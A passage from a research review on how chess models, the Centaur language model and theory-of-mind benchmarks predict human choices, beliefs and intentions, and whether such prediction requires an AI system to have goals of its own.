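This works because a predicted chess move has the same form as an action. The component that watched the host's table gave only a probability that the host would be upset, which nobody could carry out. Whenever a system predicts what a person will do next, and a machine is able to do the same thing, the prediction can be carried out unchanged. (The same is true of text, which is how a language model can be run as an agent.)

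In *Amadeus*, Hanna (2026) trained models of eight elite players, including Magnus Carlsen, only on their games against people outside the group. Hanna then had the models play one another and compared the results with 1,609 real games between the same eight people. One version of the models reproduced the players' choice of openings well enough to tell the players apart. Of the 40,320 ways to assign the eight names to the eight models, the correct one gave the best match.

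To keep the models from playing too weakly, Hanna used a rule much like that of Jacob and colleagues. It lowers a move's probability according to how much worse Stockfish rates the move than the best one available. A move rated one pawn worse keeps only about a seventh of its weight relative to the best move.

Games against people also show how much skill a predictor needs. According to Jacob and colleagues, the weakest Maia appears to play better than the people it predicts. Individual players make their own odd mistakes, and a program that always chooses the most probable move omits most of them. The strongest Maia plays worse than the 1900-rated players it models, except in very fast games. Similarly, Allie performed at only 2136 without search against opponents rated about 2500. With search, it performed at 2528.

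A network can predict more than half the moves of people who would easily beat it. Most moves in a game are fairly natural, and a strong player's advantage may lie in a few moves that the network gets wrong. This would explain how search could raise Allie's performance against experts by almost 400 rating points while raising its overall accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Yudkowsky's argument applies to those few moves, because a predictor cannot get them all right without the skill of the person it predicts.

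### Search and goals

These experiments compare predictor architectures with and without a search component. Whether the predictor has a goal is a separate question that depends more on what the training rewards and how the search results are used.

Maia's training rewarded it for giving a high probability to the move a person made and for correctly estimating who would win, but never for winning. If players rated 1100 usually overlook a certain threat, the network scores better by predicting the oversight, and it will make the same mistake when it plays on Lichess. The training games were a fixed record, and nothing that happened after a prediction fed back into the training.

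Maia's moves tend towards winning only because the people it learned from were trying to win. If the rules of chess changed so that the player who gets checkmated wins, Maia would presumably go on making the moves that people make in ordinary chess. By Shah's test with the two tic-tac-toe players, it therefore has no goal of winning, even when it is playing a game.

Allie with search is a less clear case. When Zhang and colleagues use it only to predict a person's move, its planning is one step in the prediction, as in the inverse planning programs. But when Allie plays on Lichess, it uses the same planning to choose moves for their expected outcomes, which makes it a goal-directed agent, though only at chess.

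### Why everyday intent is harder

The rules of chess define the goal. A program that predicts moves can nearly always treat winning as the player's aim, and only has to predict how well they will pursue it. This removes most of the difficulty that Armstrong and Mindermann described.

Even in chess, players don't always have the same goal. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg left out the fastest games because players in them often care more about the clock than about good moves. Sometimes a player wants to stop, and Allie predicted this fairly well. It resigned in 86.4% of the positions where the human had resigned and in 0.1% of those where the human had played on.

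Chess is also easier to model than daily life in other ways. Both players see the whole board, a position usually offers a few dozen legal moves at most, and there are records of millions of decisions by players of known strength. The host with the wrapped presents has goals that no rulebook states, and there is no large record of hosts in the same situation.

Maia might correctly predict that a player will push a pawn, but the prediction wouldn't show whether the player wanted to attack or had run out of ideas. The network may represent some of these reasons internally. Monroe and colleagues found components of Maia-3 that respond to forks (attacks on two pieces at once) and pins (where a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one). Maia-3 also predicted moves better when it was given the previous seven positions, perhaps because earlier moves reveal a plan. But its output is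 still only a move, whereas a household robot would need to know why the host wanted the table clear.

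## Language models tuned to predict human choices

Maia can predict only chess players, because its only input is a chessboard. A language model can take any situation described in words, so it allows a broader test of how narrow a system can be and still predict people well.

### Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents Centaur, a language model with 70 billion parameters, trained further on a collection of psychology experiment records called Psych-101. The collection covers 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Binz and colleagues wrote out each participant's session as text. In one experiment, people learn which trees grow well in which of two gardens. The transcript gives the instructions, then describes each tree, the key the person pressed and the points they got.

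Binz and colleagues started from Llama 3.1, a general text model from Meta. They left its parameters unchanged and added adapters, small sets of adjustable numbers that came to 0.15% of the original parameters. Llama predicts every word of a text, but this further training counted errors only at the words that record a person's choice. The score for each choice is:

loss = −ln(probability given to the choice the person made)

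The loss is in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. Assigning a probability of 0.5 to the person's actual choice gives a loss of 0.69 nats, a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11, and a probability of 1 gives 0.

Binz and colleagues held out a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur's average loss on their choices was 0.44 nats, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. This means Centaur typically gave a probability of about 0.64 to the choice a person made, compared with about 0.56 for Llama and 0.57 for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where a comparison was possible.

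Centaur also did well on experiments outside its training data. Psych-101 includes a game in which people choose spaceships that take them to planets with treasure. On a version with magic carpets, which is not in Psych-101, Centaur's loss was 0.51, compared with 0.61 for a specialised model. Logical reasoning was an entirely new domain, and there Centaur's loss was 1.65, compared with 1.92 for Llama. This was an improvement, but Centaur still typically gave the person's actual answer a probability of only 0.19. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) later found that Centaur also predicted people better than its base model on further new tasks, although the usual post-training of AI assistants makes such predictions worse.

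### How small can the model be?

A 70-billion-parameter model trained on a vast range of text is hardly narrow. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) tested how large a model needs to be to make these predictions. They trained fourteen models of 135 million to 14 billion parameters on Psych-101, starting from four families of openly available text models.

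For new participants in familiar experiments, size hardly mattered. Oh and Gobet's main comparison covers eight models from two families, Qwen and Llama, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their average losses ran only from 0.509 to 0.537 nats, or typical probabilities of about 0.60 and 0.58. A copy of Centaur that Oh and Gobet trained themselves scored 0.524, in the middle of the range. (Centaur's published 0.44 is an average over individual choices, while these figures are averages over experiments, so the two aren't comparable.)

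With the smallest adapters, a model needed 8 billion parameters to match Centaur, but with larger adapters, models with 0.6 billion and 1 billion parameters were enough. Training the 0.6-billion model took about four hours on a single processor. The extra training on human choices improved the eight models by 0.188 nats on average, about ten times the gain from using the largest Qwen model instead of the smallest.

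On eighteen experiments that were not in Psych-101, the same eight models had losses from 0.788 to 1.033 nats, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 0.45 and 0.36. The spread was nearly nine times as wide, and the largest model in each family did best. The higher losses don't by themselves show that the models predicted worse, since some experiments are harder to predict than others. The table shows what size contributes by giving a Qwen model's advantage over one a tenth of its size, before and after training on human choices.

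| | Before training on choices | After training on choices |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar experiments | 0.062 nats | 0.014 nats |
| New experiments | 0.118 nats | 0.104 nats |

Training on human choices made up for a model's small size only in the experiments that the training covered. In other experiments, larger models kept most of their advantage. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, with no training on human choices, scored 0.869 on the new experiments, better than eleven of the fourteen models that had such training. General knowledge from text was often more useful in unfamiliar settings than millions of examples of human choices.

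### Do these models use the task?

These results would mean less if the models only continued patterns in the choices, without using information about the experiments. Someone who has pressed J five times in a row will often press it again, whatever the task. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that much of Centaur's advantage comes from such patterns. Centaur could beat the specialised models without a description of the task, and on other tasks it did worse than them when Xie and Zhu removed the earlier choices.

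Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, ran similar tests on the four tasks that Centaur predicted best. With the instructions deleted, Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four. With everything except the choices deleted, it beat them on two. They also replaced the instructions with one to always answer J. A model that followed this instruction would have predicted people's choices very badly, but Centaur again beat the specialised models on all four tasks. They conclude that Centaur does not really understand instructions.

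The last test seems to be weaker evidence than it looks. Centaur was trained to predict what a participant did, and the rest of the transcript showed a participant who was plainly not pressing J every time, so it was reasonable to predict that the participant would keep ignoring the instruction. Centaur also predicted better with the original text than with any of the altered versions, so it used some of what Liu and Ding had removed.

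Oh and Gobet tested the criticism more widely, on 27 experiments, using their own eight models instead of Centaur. They removed parts of the transcript in stages and measured how much of the model's advantage over guessing survived:

retention = (ln k − loss with text removed) / (ln k − loss with full text)

Here k is the number of possible answers, and ln k is the loss from giving each the same probability. With two answers, that loss is 0.69 nats. If a model's loss rises from 0.49 to 0.59 when some text is missing, it has kept half of its advantage over uniform guessing.

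| What the model could read | Retention |
|---|---|
| Full transcript | 1.00 |
| No instructions | 0.84 |
| Details of stimuli and feedback replaced by phrases such as "a shape" or "some points" | −0.12 |
| Only past choices and a list of allowed answers | −0.26 |

Masking what participants saw and the feedback they got accounted for 75.7% of the total drop, removing the instructions for 12.5%, and deleting the sentences around the choices for the remaining 11.7%. Oh and Gobet confirm that past choices help a lot with prediction on the two sequential tasks that Xie and Zhu examined, but they are not enough on average across the 27 experiments.

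The figure of 75.7% probably overstates how much the models relied on this content. Negative retention means a model did worse than guessing evenly, and missing information alone wouldn't necessarily cause that. Some of the drop presumably occurred because the masked transcripts were unlike anything in the training data.

Another of Oh and Gobet's tests avoids most of this problem because it only shuffles the order of earlier turns. In one experiment, people pick the odd one out of three objects, and each trio is independent of the last. Shuffling the earlier trios barely changed the models' predictions. In another experiment, people choose between money now and more money later, and each offer depends on their previous answer. Here shuffling did change the predictions, as it should.

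*Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) tested Centaur on nine studies of how programmers read code, a subject far from its training experiments. Centaur matched the programmers' answers more closely than Llama did. It also relied less than Llama on the programmers' earlier answers and benefited more from information about the task. The critics have shown that Centaur uses shortcuts where they work, but these results make it hard to maintain that it uses nothing else.

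### Is understanding intent "AI-complete"?

Computer scientists informally call a problem AI-complete if they think solving it would take general intelligence. The name is based on "NP-complete", a term from the theory of computation for a set of problems where a fast method for solving any one would give a fast method for solving all the others. Traditional examples of AI-complete problems include understanding language and dealing with surprises in everyday tasks.

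The argument for adding intent to the list is that what a person means can depend on any fact. A robot has to know about presents to clear the host's table, about funerals and winter to pack a suitcase for a funeral in Helsinki in January, and about mathematics to tidy up somebody's proof. No set of topics covers every request, so a system that handles all of them needs the knowledge and reasoning of a general intelligence. Some people go further and conclude that anything close to a solution would carry all the risks of general AI. The introduction to Mitchell's column in Quanta Magazine contains a related claim, that the problem "requires understanding intelligence itself", though this is more about what researchers must understand than what the machine must be able to do.

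Mathematicians prove that NP-complete problems are linked by showing how to translate one into another. A similar argument applies loosely to intent. To predict the next line of a mathematician's proof, a system may have to find the proof, just as Yudkowsky's predictor had to factor a number. But as with chess, this holds only for perfect prediction.

Oh and Gobet's results support part of the argument. In known settings, a model with 0.6 billion parameters predicted people's choices as well as one more than a hundred times larger. In new settings, accuracy tended to rise with model size, and general knowledge also helped, as the argument would lead us to expect. But there was no sign that a model needs general intelligence to predict people at all in a new setting. Even the largest of these models was far from being able to do everything a person can.

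The small models may also be less narrow than their size suggests, because they all started as general text models. Training on the human choices in Psych-101 greatly improved the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on the familiar experiments, from 0.731 to 0.528 (lower is better), but the model could already read the transcripts. Nobody in these studies trained a network on the choices alone, so we know that a small general model is enough for familiar experiments, but not whether a predictor with no general language training would be.

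### Breadth of knowledge and goals

The AI-completeness argument is about breadth, so it bears on the knowledge step but doesn't settle the agency step. Neither of Oh and Gobet's findings about size supports the agency step either. Their small and large models had the same training objective, and the larger ones transferred better although nothing in that training rewarded them for bringing about an outcome. The choices were a fixed record, so training on them fits Bengio and colleagues' description of consequence-invariant training. However, Oh and Gobet did not test whether any model had goals, and the earlier training on human writing might have produced some.

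None of these models has a planner in its code, but Centaur can imitate people who plan. In the spaceship game, some people repeat whatever choice was rewarded last time, and others work out which ship is likely to reach the better planet. When Binz and colleagues had Centaur play the game, its runs included both styles and mixtures of them, much as people's do. The network may do some planning internally to achieve this.

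A short program is enough to let Centaur play a game. The program picks a choice using Centaur's probabilities, adds the choice and its result to the transcript, and repeats. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) used this method to compare how well Centaur predicts with how well it acts. In one game, a player chooses between two options for 100 turns. One option pays off 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swap after 50 turns. Centaur predicted a simulated learner's choices better than a version of Llama trained to follow instructions. But when the models played the game, Llama switched to the better option much as the learner did, while Centaur switched only weakly and in some runs never switched.

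Namazova and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with a model that mostly predicts a repeat of the last choice. It is right on most turns because people usually repeat their choices, but when it plays on its own, it gets stuck. A system that chose its moves to win points would have a reason to switch. The failure shows that one model can predict choices better than another and still play worse. It doesn't prove that Centaur has no goals, since an incompetent agent would fail too.

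Centaur acts more like people when each choice is independent of the others. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) had it make unconnected choices between pairs of products, without feedback. An automated system then developed theories of choice from Centaur's answers alone. The better of its two final theories predicted people's choices in ten real experiments with an average squared error of 0.021, compared with 0.110 and 0.161 for two standard theories. Theories that the same system had developed from those ten experiments had an error of 0.018.

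### Laboratory choices and personal purposes

Psychologists usually tell the people in an experiment what to aim for and give them a few allowed answers. As with chess, the model mostly has to predict how people will pursue a goal someone else has set. This may be one reason deleting the instructions hurt the performance of Oh and Gobet's models so little, since the goal was often clear from the points people won or lost.

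Like Maia, Centaur outputs only a choice, without the reason for it. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) objects that Centaur is a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism of thought. This objection is serious if Centaur is meant as a theory of the mind. It matters less for the question of agency, because a predictor with no humanlike mind would be a welcome result.

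Experiments reveal personal traits when the choices depend on taste, such as how much risk someone will accept or how fairly they will share money. Psych-101 can't be used to test whether such traits carry over from one situation to another, because it doesn't track individuals across experiments. For *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) therefore had 601 people each do several of twelve tasks, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict a person's choices in one task from their behaviour in another.

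On tasks that involve risk or delay, the model's loss was 0.889 nats when it was given no record of the person's behaviour elsewhere, 0.858 with a different person's record, and 0.790 with the right person's. So it learned something about the individual. Its gains over a same-sized version of Centaur were smaller on tasks that were not in its training data. Asano and colleagues point out that their tasks leave out much of everyday decision-making, which is where a helper would most often have to infer an unstated purpose.

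## Language models answering theory-of-mind questions

Maia and Centaur predict what a person will do without giving the reason. Psychologists have long used tests that ask about the reason directly. A child hears a short story, then says what one of the characters thinks, wants or means. Since 2023, researchers have given many of these tests to language models. The tests measure literal theory of mind, the ability to report or predict correctly what someone else believes or will do. (Choosing one's own actions well in the light of those beliefs is a different skill, though Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, found that GPT-5 adapts its play to its opponent in a simple game.)

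### The false-belief test

The Sally-Anne test is one false-belief test. In another, Sam finds a bag she has never seen before. It is full of popcorn but labeled "chocolate," and she can't see inside. She reads the label. What does she believe is in the bag? The right answer is chocolate. Someone who answers popcorn has reported what is in the bag instead of what Sam believes is in it.

The test works only because Sam wrongly believes the bag contains chocolate. If she were right, the answer wouldn't show whether the respondent had used her belief or the facts. Children develop this ability between the ages of four and six, according to Keller and Eisenmann's *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026).

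In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski tested several language models on stories like this. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, gave a probability of 99% that Sam believes the bag is full of chocolate, and 100% that she will see popcorn when she opens it. In Kosinski's 2024 study, GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, which *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) describes as comparable to the performance of six-year-old children. Keller and Eisenmann add that a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis had written forty new tasks, to prevent the models from relying on memorised ones.

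Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, then changed details of the stories so that the character would no longer hold a false belief. When the bag was transparent, GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability that Sam believed it held chocolate. When Sam had filled the bag with popcorn and written the label herself, the probability was 87%. In another story, Mark moves John's cat from a basket to a box, and GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that Mark thought the cat was in the basket. Ullman compares this to a machine that gets a hundred small multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average score is over 99%, but the one failure suggests that it memorised its answers.

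In a passage in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), Kosinski describes Ullman's variants as eight true-belief scenarios made from two of the forty tasks. The description is fair, but it also shows why the variants were needed. A model that had learned only that people in such stories are always mistaken would pass the original tasks and fail all eight variants.

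Two later findings make the models' failures on Ullman's variants harder to interpret. Keller and Eisenmann report that Pi and colleagues traced many of the errors to poor knowledge of the physical world, and that many disappeared when Pi's team spelled out what a transparent bag lets people see. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave the variants to 757 people, who also failed on half of them.

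Strachan and colleagues also compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 with people on a wider set of tests, and wrote new items for each published test to rule out memorisation. Both the people and the models did almost perfectly on standard false-belief stories. GPT-4 did better than people at recognising irony and understanding hints, such as when a friend by a closed window remarks that it's hot.

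GPT-4 did worse than people at recognising a faux pas. In one story, Jill has just bought new curtains and Lisa tells her they are horrible. Asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 tended to answer that there wasn't enough information to tell. When Strachan and colleagues asked instead whether it was more likely that she knew or that she didn't, GPT-4 got every item right. It could make the inference, but tended not to give it as an answer to the original question. Llama 2 beat people on the original test, but probably only because it tended to answer that characters didn't know.

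### What Mary knows and what she will do

By 2024 the standard stories were too easy to show differences between good models. In *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) therefore tested whether models that correctly report what a character knows can also use that information. The collection has 1,147 two-sentence stories, with three questions each. Language models wrote 3,600 candidates, and Gu and colleagues kept those that three human checkers all judged valid. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "believes", so a model has to infer who knows what from everyday knowledge.

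In one story from Gu and colleagues, Mary picks up a tube of mouldy crisps in a supermarket and walks to the till. The first question is whether she is likely to be aware of the mould. She isn't, because nobody can see through the tube. The second is whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould. She will pay, since she can't report something she doesn't know about. For the third question, the researchers state that Mary paid and ask whether that was reasonable. It was, because she didn't know about the mould.

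The latest version of the study covers 21 models, up to GPT-5. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of them.

| Model | What she knows | What she will do | Whether her act was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

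Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o's score of 15% is too low to come from guessing, and suggests that it usually judges Mary as if she knew about the mould. People answer the three kinds of question more consistently than GPT-4o does.

Asking a model to think step by step helped only a little. It raised GPT-4o's score on predicting behaviour from 49.5% to 62.8%, but slightly lowered Llama 3.1's. In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o wrote at length about the danger and concluded that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. Its reasoning left out the fact that the neighbour didn't know about the snake. The two best models in the table write out long reasoning before they answer, but so does GPT-5, which did slightly worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet at predicting behaviour.

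Gu and colleagues got much better results by showing the model the first question again, along with its own answer, before asking about behaviour. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour, and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgement. GPT-4o's rose to 82.8% on behaviour but only to 42.2% on judgement. This reminder contained no new facts about the story, though it was a hint that Mary's knowledge mattered. The models often seem not to notice that they need to consider what the character knows.

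The model answers all three questions with a prediction or judgement about Mary, and takes no action of its own. The gap is between one prediction and another, so it is not evidence about whether using knowledge of other minds requires an agent. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a few lines of text closed most of the gap, without further training and without giving the model a goal.

### Intentions, and the models of 2026

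A false-belief story tests whether a model can identify what a character believes. To model intent, a system also has to identify what the character wants. *CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers both with 591 illustrated stories based on a set of tests that psychologists use with children. The model answers several questions in its own words as each story unfolds, and a story counts as correct only if every answer is right. In 399 of the stories, the text contains all the information needed, and in the other 192, some of it is only in the pictures.

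The table shows the percentage of stories that people and two of the stronger models got right. The first three columns cover the stories shown with complete text and no pictures.

| | Text: all | Text: belief | Text: intention | Pictures needed: all | Pictures needed: intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.1 | 84.4 | 66.7 | 52.0 | 40.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.5 | 96.2 | 76.2 | 53.7 | 24.4 |
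| Claude Opus 4.7 | 93.2 | 98.1 | 90.5 | 62.5 | 26.8 |

On written stories, the best model did clearly better than the people on questions about both intention and belief. The comparison is rough, because the people were eight unpaid volunteers who sometimes lost marks for answers that were too short. Judging from the percentages, there were also probably only about 21 written stories about intention, so a single story changes the score by almost five points. Both models now have stronger successors, so current models may do better than the table shows.

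The models did badly on questions about intention when they needed the pictures to answer. In one story, a girl asks her father to pack her the big cookie. There are three cookies, but from where he stands he can see only the small one and the medium one, so he will pack the medium one. Most models, including GPT-5.4, answered that he would pack the largest. When told that he had packed the medium one, they made up a reason, such as that the largest was too much for a snack. As in the problem of the host's table, what a listener takes a request to mean depends on what the listener can see. But the models' errors may come from misreading the picture rather than from misunderstanding the father's intention.

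Written stories can also be hard when they involve one person's belief about what another person believes. In one story, Leo tells his mother he wants a red car, then changes his mind and shouts that he wants a robot, but she doesn't hear. The shop has no cars left, so she buys a robot and apologises that the toy he asked for was sold out. Leo is surprised to find a robot in the bag. To explain why, a model has to realise that Leo thought his mother had heard him. Claude Opus 4.7 got 57.1% of stories like this right and GPT-5.4 got 47.6%, compared with 25.0% for the volunteers.

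*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on real conversations in which people sought counselling or emotional support, or one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity. Given part of a conversation, most of the models could pick out a speaker's beliefs, desires and intentions from four options at least 80% of the time. The models were then given only a description of the speaker's mental state, without the conversation, and asked which of four continuations fitted it. Most scored around 25%, which is what guessing would give, or lower. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 83%.

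Yadav and colleagues call this second task functional theory of mind. Under this report's definitions it is still literal theory of mind, because the model predicts what other people will say and does not have to act. The task is also unusually hard. Human checkers often disagreed about these items, and Yadav and colleagues discarded nearly half of them, although a professional expert answered all 20 items in a sample correctly. Gemini 3 Pro's result shows that a language model can predict behaviour from a mental state without cues from the conversation. When Yadav and colleagues gave Gemini's written reasoning to weaker models, the weaker models' scores rose by up to 76 percentage points.

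### Tracking beliefs inside the network

Test scores don't show how a model reached its answers, so researchers have looked inside the networks. A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a series of layers. At every layer, each token has an internal state, a long list of numbers that later layers use.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an early experiment in which Zhu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal states of two small models as they processed false-belief stories. The classifiers could recover both what the main character believed and what was really the case, so the models represented the two separately. But a model might contain information that it never uses. To find out what it uses, researchers have to change the internal state and see whether the answer changes.

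In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced how Llama 3, a model with 70 billion parameters, answers questions about characters' beliefs. In a typical story, Bob fills one container with beer, Carla fills another with coffee, and neither knows what the other did. The model is then asked what Carla believes her container holds. Because the question comes after the story, the model first attaches a marker to each character, container and drink that records whether it came first or second. When the question arrives, the model uses the markers for Carla and her container to find the marker for the matching drink, "second", and uses that marker to retrieve the word "coffee" from the story. Prakash and colleagues call each of these steps a lookback.

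Prakash and colleagues tested this account by copying internal states between stories. Suppose a second story introduces the characters in the opposite order and has new drinks, so that the right answer is tea, the first drink mentioned. They copied the model's internal state at the last token of such a story into the run on the first story. If the state already contained the word "tea", the model should answer tea. With states from layers 34 to 52, it answered beer, which is wrong for both stories. But beer is the first drink in the original story, so the state must have contained the marker "first" but not yet the word "tea". With states from after layer 56, the model answered tea in all 80 test cases.

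A similar swap worked for information about what characters can see. In some stories, one character couldn't observe the other, so the correct answer about the other's drink was "unknown". When Prakash and colleagues copied in the internal states from a version where the first character could observe the second, the model named the drink instead. They found the same mechanism in two other models, though they ran these experiments only on simple stories that the model already answered correctly.

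*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) examines how a model keeps belief and fact apart when it answers. Suppose Anna believes a cup is blue, but it is really red. Steele and colleagues found one part of the model's internal state that holds the colour and another that selects whose version to report. Changing the first part affected the answer about reality almost as strongly as the answer about Anna's belief, so that part doesn't distinguish between them. They then replaced the second part with internal state copied from a text about a different object in a different colour. In every case, the model switched from the cup's real colour to the colour Anna believed it was, or the other way round, and never gave the colour from the other text. In one model, removing the part that selects Anna's version reduced correct answers about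 her belief from 96% to zero.

These mechanisms store information and retrieve it for the right person. Neither study needed a planner to explain the answers, or anything that compares the effects of possible answers on a reader. Most of Steele and colleagues' experiments also used base models, which have had no post-training. The models with the best test scores have all had post-training, so they are not clean examples of predictors. Base models come much closer, but Steele and colleagues tested them only on simple statements about colours and materials. Three fairly small models, with 7 billion parameters each, could reliably work out what a character believed from what she had seen, but three with 3 billion could not.

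The experiments may also help explain the mouldy crisps result. When Steele and colleagues asked about the cup's colour without mentioning Anna or reality, the models usually gave the real colour. A question about whether Mary will pay doesn't mention her beliefs either, so a model might answer it from the facts, and a reminder about her beliefs might make it answer from those instead. This is only a guess, because neither team looked inside a model while it predicted what a character would do.

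### Patterns or minds?

Some researchers still doubt that language models have a theory of mind. They suspect that the models match patterns in the text and have no general account of how beliefs and desires lead to actions. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested for such an account in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*. GPT-4o's answers were close to human judgements on a simple task, but it failed a logically equivalent one. Its predictions of people's actions were also often inconsistent with the mental states it inferred from their actions.

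The maze program could not be inconsistent in this way, because it uses the same formula to infer goals and to predict steps. GPT-4o evidently has no single model that it uses for both. But GPT-4o is old by now, and newer models may not have the same fault.

If the objection were right about all language models, their test scores would not be evidence of intent modelling, and the models could not be counterexamples to the agency step. The agency step could still be false, because a system that doesn't model minds is not evidence about what modelling minds requires. The practical damage would be greater, because a guardrail that recognised harm only in familiar kinds of story would be least reliable when an AI agent did something new.

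Newer studies try to rule out shortcuts. A model could pass published tests by memorising them, so Strachan and colleagues wrote new items, and GPT-4 did about as well on these as on the originals. A model could also repeat the last colour mentioned, so Steele and colleagues randomised the order of the clauses and put two colours in each story. They also changed only which of two painters a character had watched. In one 7-billion-parameter model, this changed the answer about the character's belief in 99% of cases. A model that recognised only the general pattern of a false-belief story would not respond so precisely to one detail.

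*OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) has the model list what every character in a story believes, including beliefs about other characters' beliefs, instead of checking only its final answer. Suppose Alice puts a ball in a box and moves it to a basket after Bob has left. A model may correctly say that Bob will look in the box, but also say that Bob thinks Alice believes the ball is in the basket. Bob has no reason to think that, since he didn't see her move it. An ordinary false-belief question would not reveal this mistake.

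Across 895 stories, the best model scored 61.6% on a measure that falls when a model leaves out beliefs or adds wrong ones. Models had particular trouble identifying which facts each character knew. They probably do better than the score suggests, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists and Bawatneh and colleagues checked its method against human annotations on only 21 stories. A model could lose marks for leaving out a belief that few people would think worth listing. Still, when a model gets the final answer right but the beliefs behind it wrong, at least part of its success must come from something other than a complete account of what each character knows.

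## Language models that must act on what others believe

The models in those tests only had to answer questions, but a household robot also has to decide what to do. Suppose a guest moves the wrapped presents to another room while the host is out. A helpful robot would tell the host where they are when she gets back, without anyone asking it what she believes.

*How Far Are Large Language Models from Agents with Theory-of-Mind?* (Zhou, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) tested an early version of this step with about 500 false-belief stories. In one, Nathan moves a suit from a cupboard to a basket after Owen has left. The usual question is where Owen will look for it. Zhou's team instead added that both men plan to use the suit soon, and asked the model who would benefit more from being given information. The answer is Owen, because Nathan already knows where the suit is.

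GPT-4 answered 93% of the usual questions correctly but chose the right person to help only 50% of the time, compared with 26% for guessing. The models did much better when the prompt stated that Owen would look in the cupboard, so their main difficulty was identifying the relevant fact. Prompting GPT-4 to predict what might happen next and then consider whom it could help raised its score to 71%. Gu and colleagues saw a similar improvement when they reminded models what Mary knew about the mouldy crisps. But GPT-4 was choosing from a list of options, and its choice had no consequences.

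### Prediction error and regret

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give separate measures for predicting other agents and for acting well towards them. They measure the first, literal theory of mind, by the distance between predicted and actual behaviour. In their experiments, this is the percentage of moves predicted wrongly. The same measure can also cover beliefs and intentions.

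Functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to the other agent. Its measure is regret, the reward lost compared with the best possible response to that agent:

regret = sum over all rounds of (reward from the best response − reward received)

Dividing by the number of rounds gives the average loss per round. Neither measure depends on how the system works inside, and a system can have low regret without any explicit model of its partner.

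Riemer and colleagues also calculate what the regret would have been if the system had always chosen the best reply to its own prediction. If this figure is low and the actual regret is high, the system predicted well but did not use its predictions.

### Rock, paper, scissors

Their simplest test is 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner that always plays the same move. A win earns 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. If the partner always plays rock, the best response is paper, which earns 1 point a round. Choosing at random earns 0 on average, so its regret is 1 point a round.

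The table compares four language models with a simple program that tabulates past results. The researchers used separate prompts to have each language model choose its own move and predict its partner's.

| Player | Partner's moves predicted | Points lost per round | Points lost if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| Llama 2 70B, base model | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
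| Llama 2 70B, chat version | 92.1% | 0.857 | 0.119 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |

The base version of Llama 2 predicted its partner's moves almost perfectly but played about as well as a random player. When the partner plays rock, the best reply is paper. If the model wrongly predicts scissors, its best reply is rock, which draws and scores 1 point less than paper. If it wrongly predicts paper, its best reply is scissors, which loses and scores 2 points less. A wrong prediction therefore reduces the score by about 1.5 points on average, so a 3.2% error rate gives an expected loss of 0.048 points per prediction.

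Mixing rock, paper and scissors evenly is sensible against a clever opponent because it leaves no pattern to exploit. But it misses an easy win in most rounds against an opponent who plays rock a hundred times.

At all three model sizes tested, instruction tuning, the kind of post-training that produces the chat versions, made Llama 2 worse at prediction and apparently better at play. The fall in accuracy is well supported, but the improvement in play is less certain because the margins of error overlap at every size. Riemer and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning favours interactive decisions and moves a model away from its original task of predicting what comes next. This fits Binz and colleagues' finding that post-training makes models worse at predicting people.

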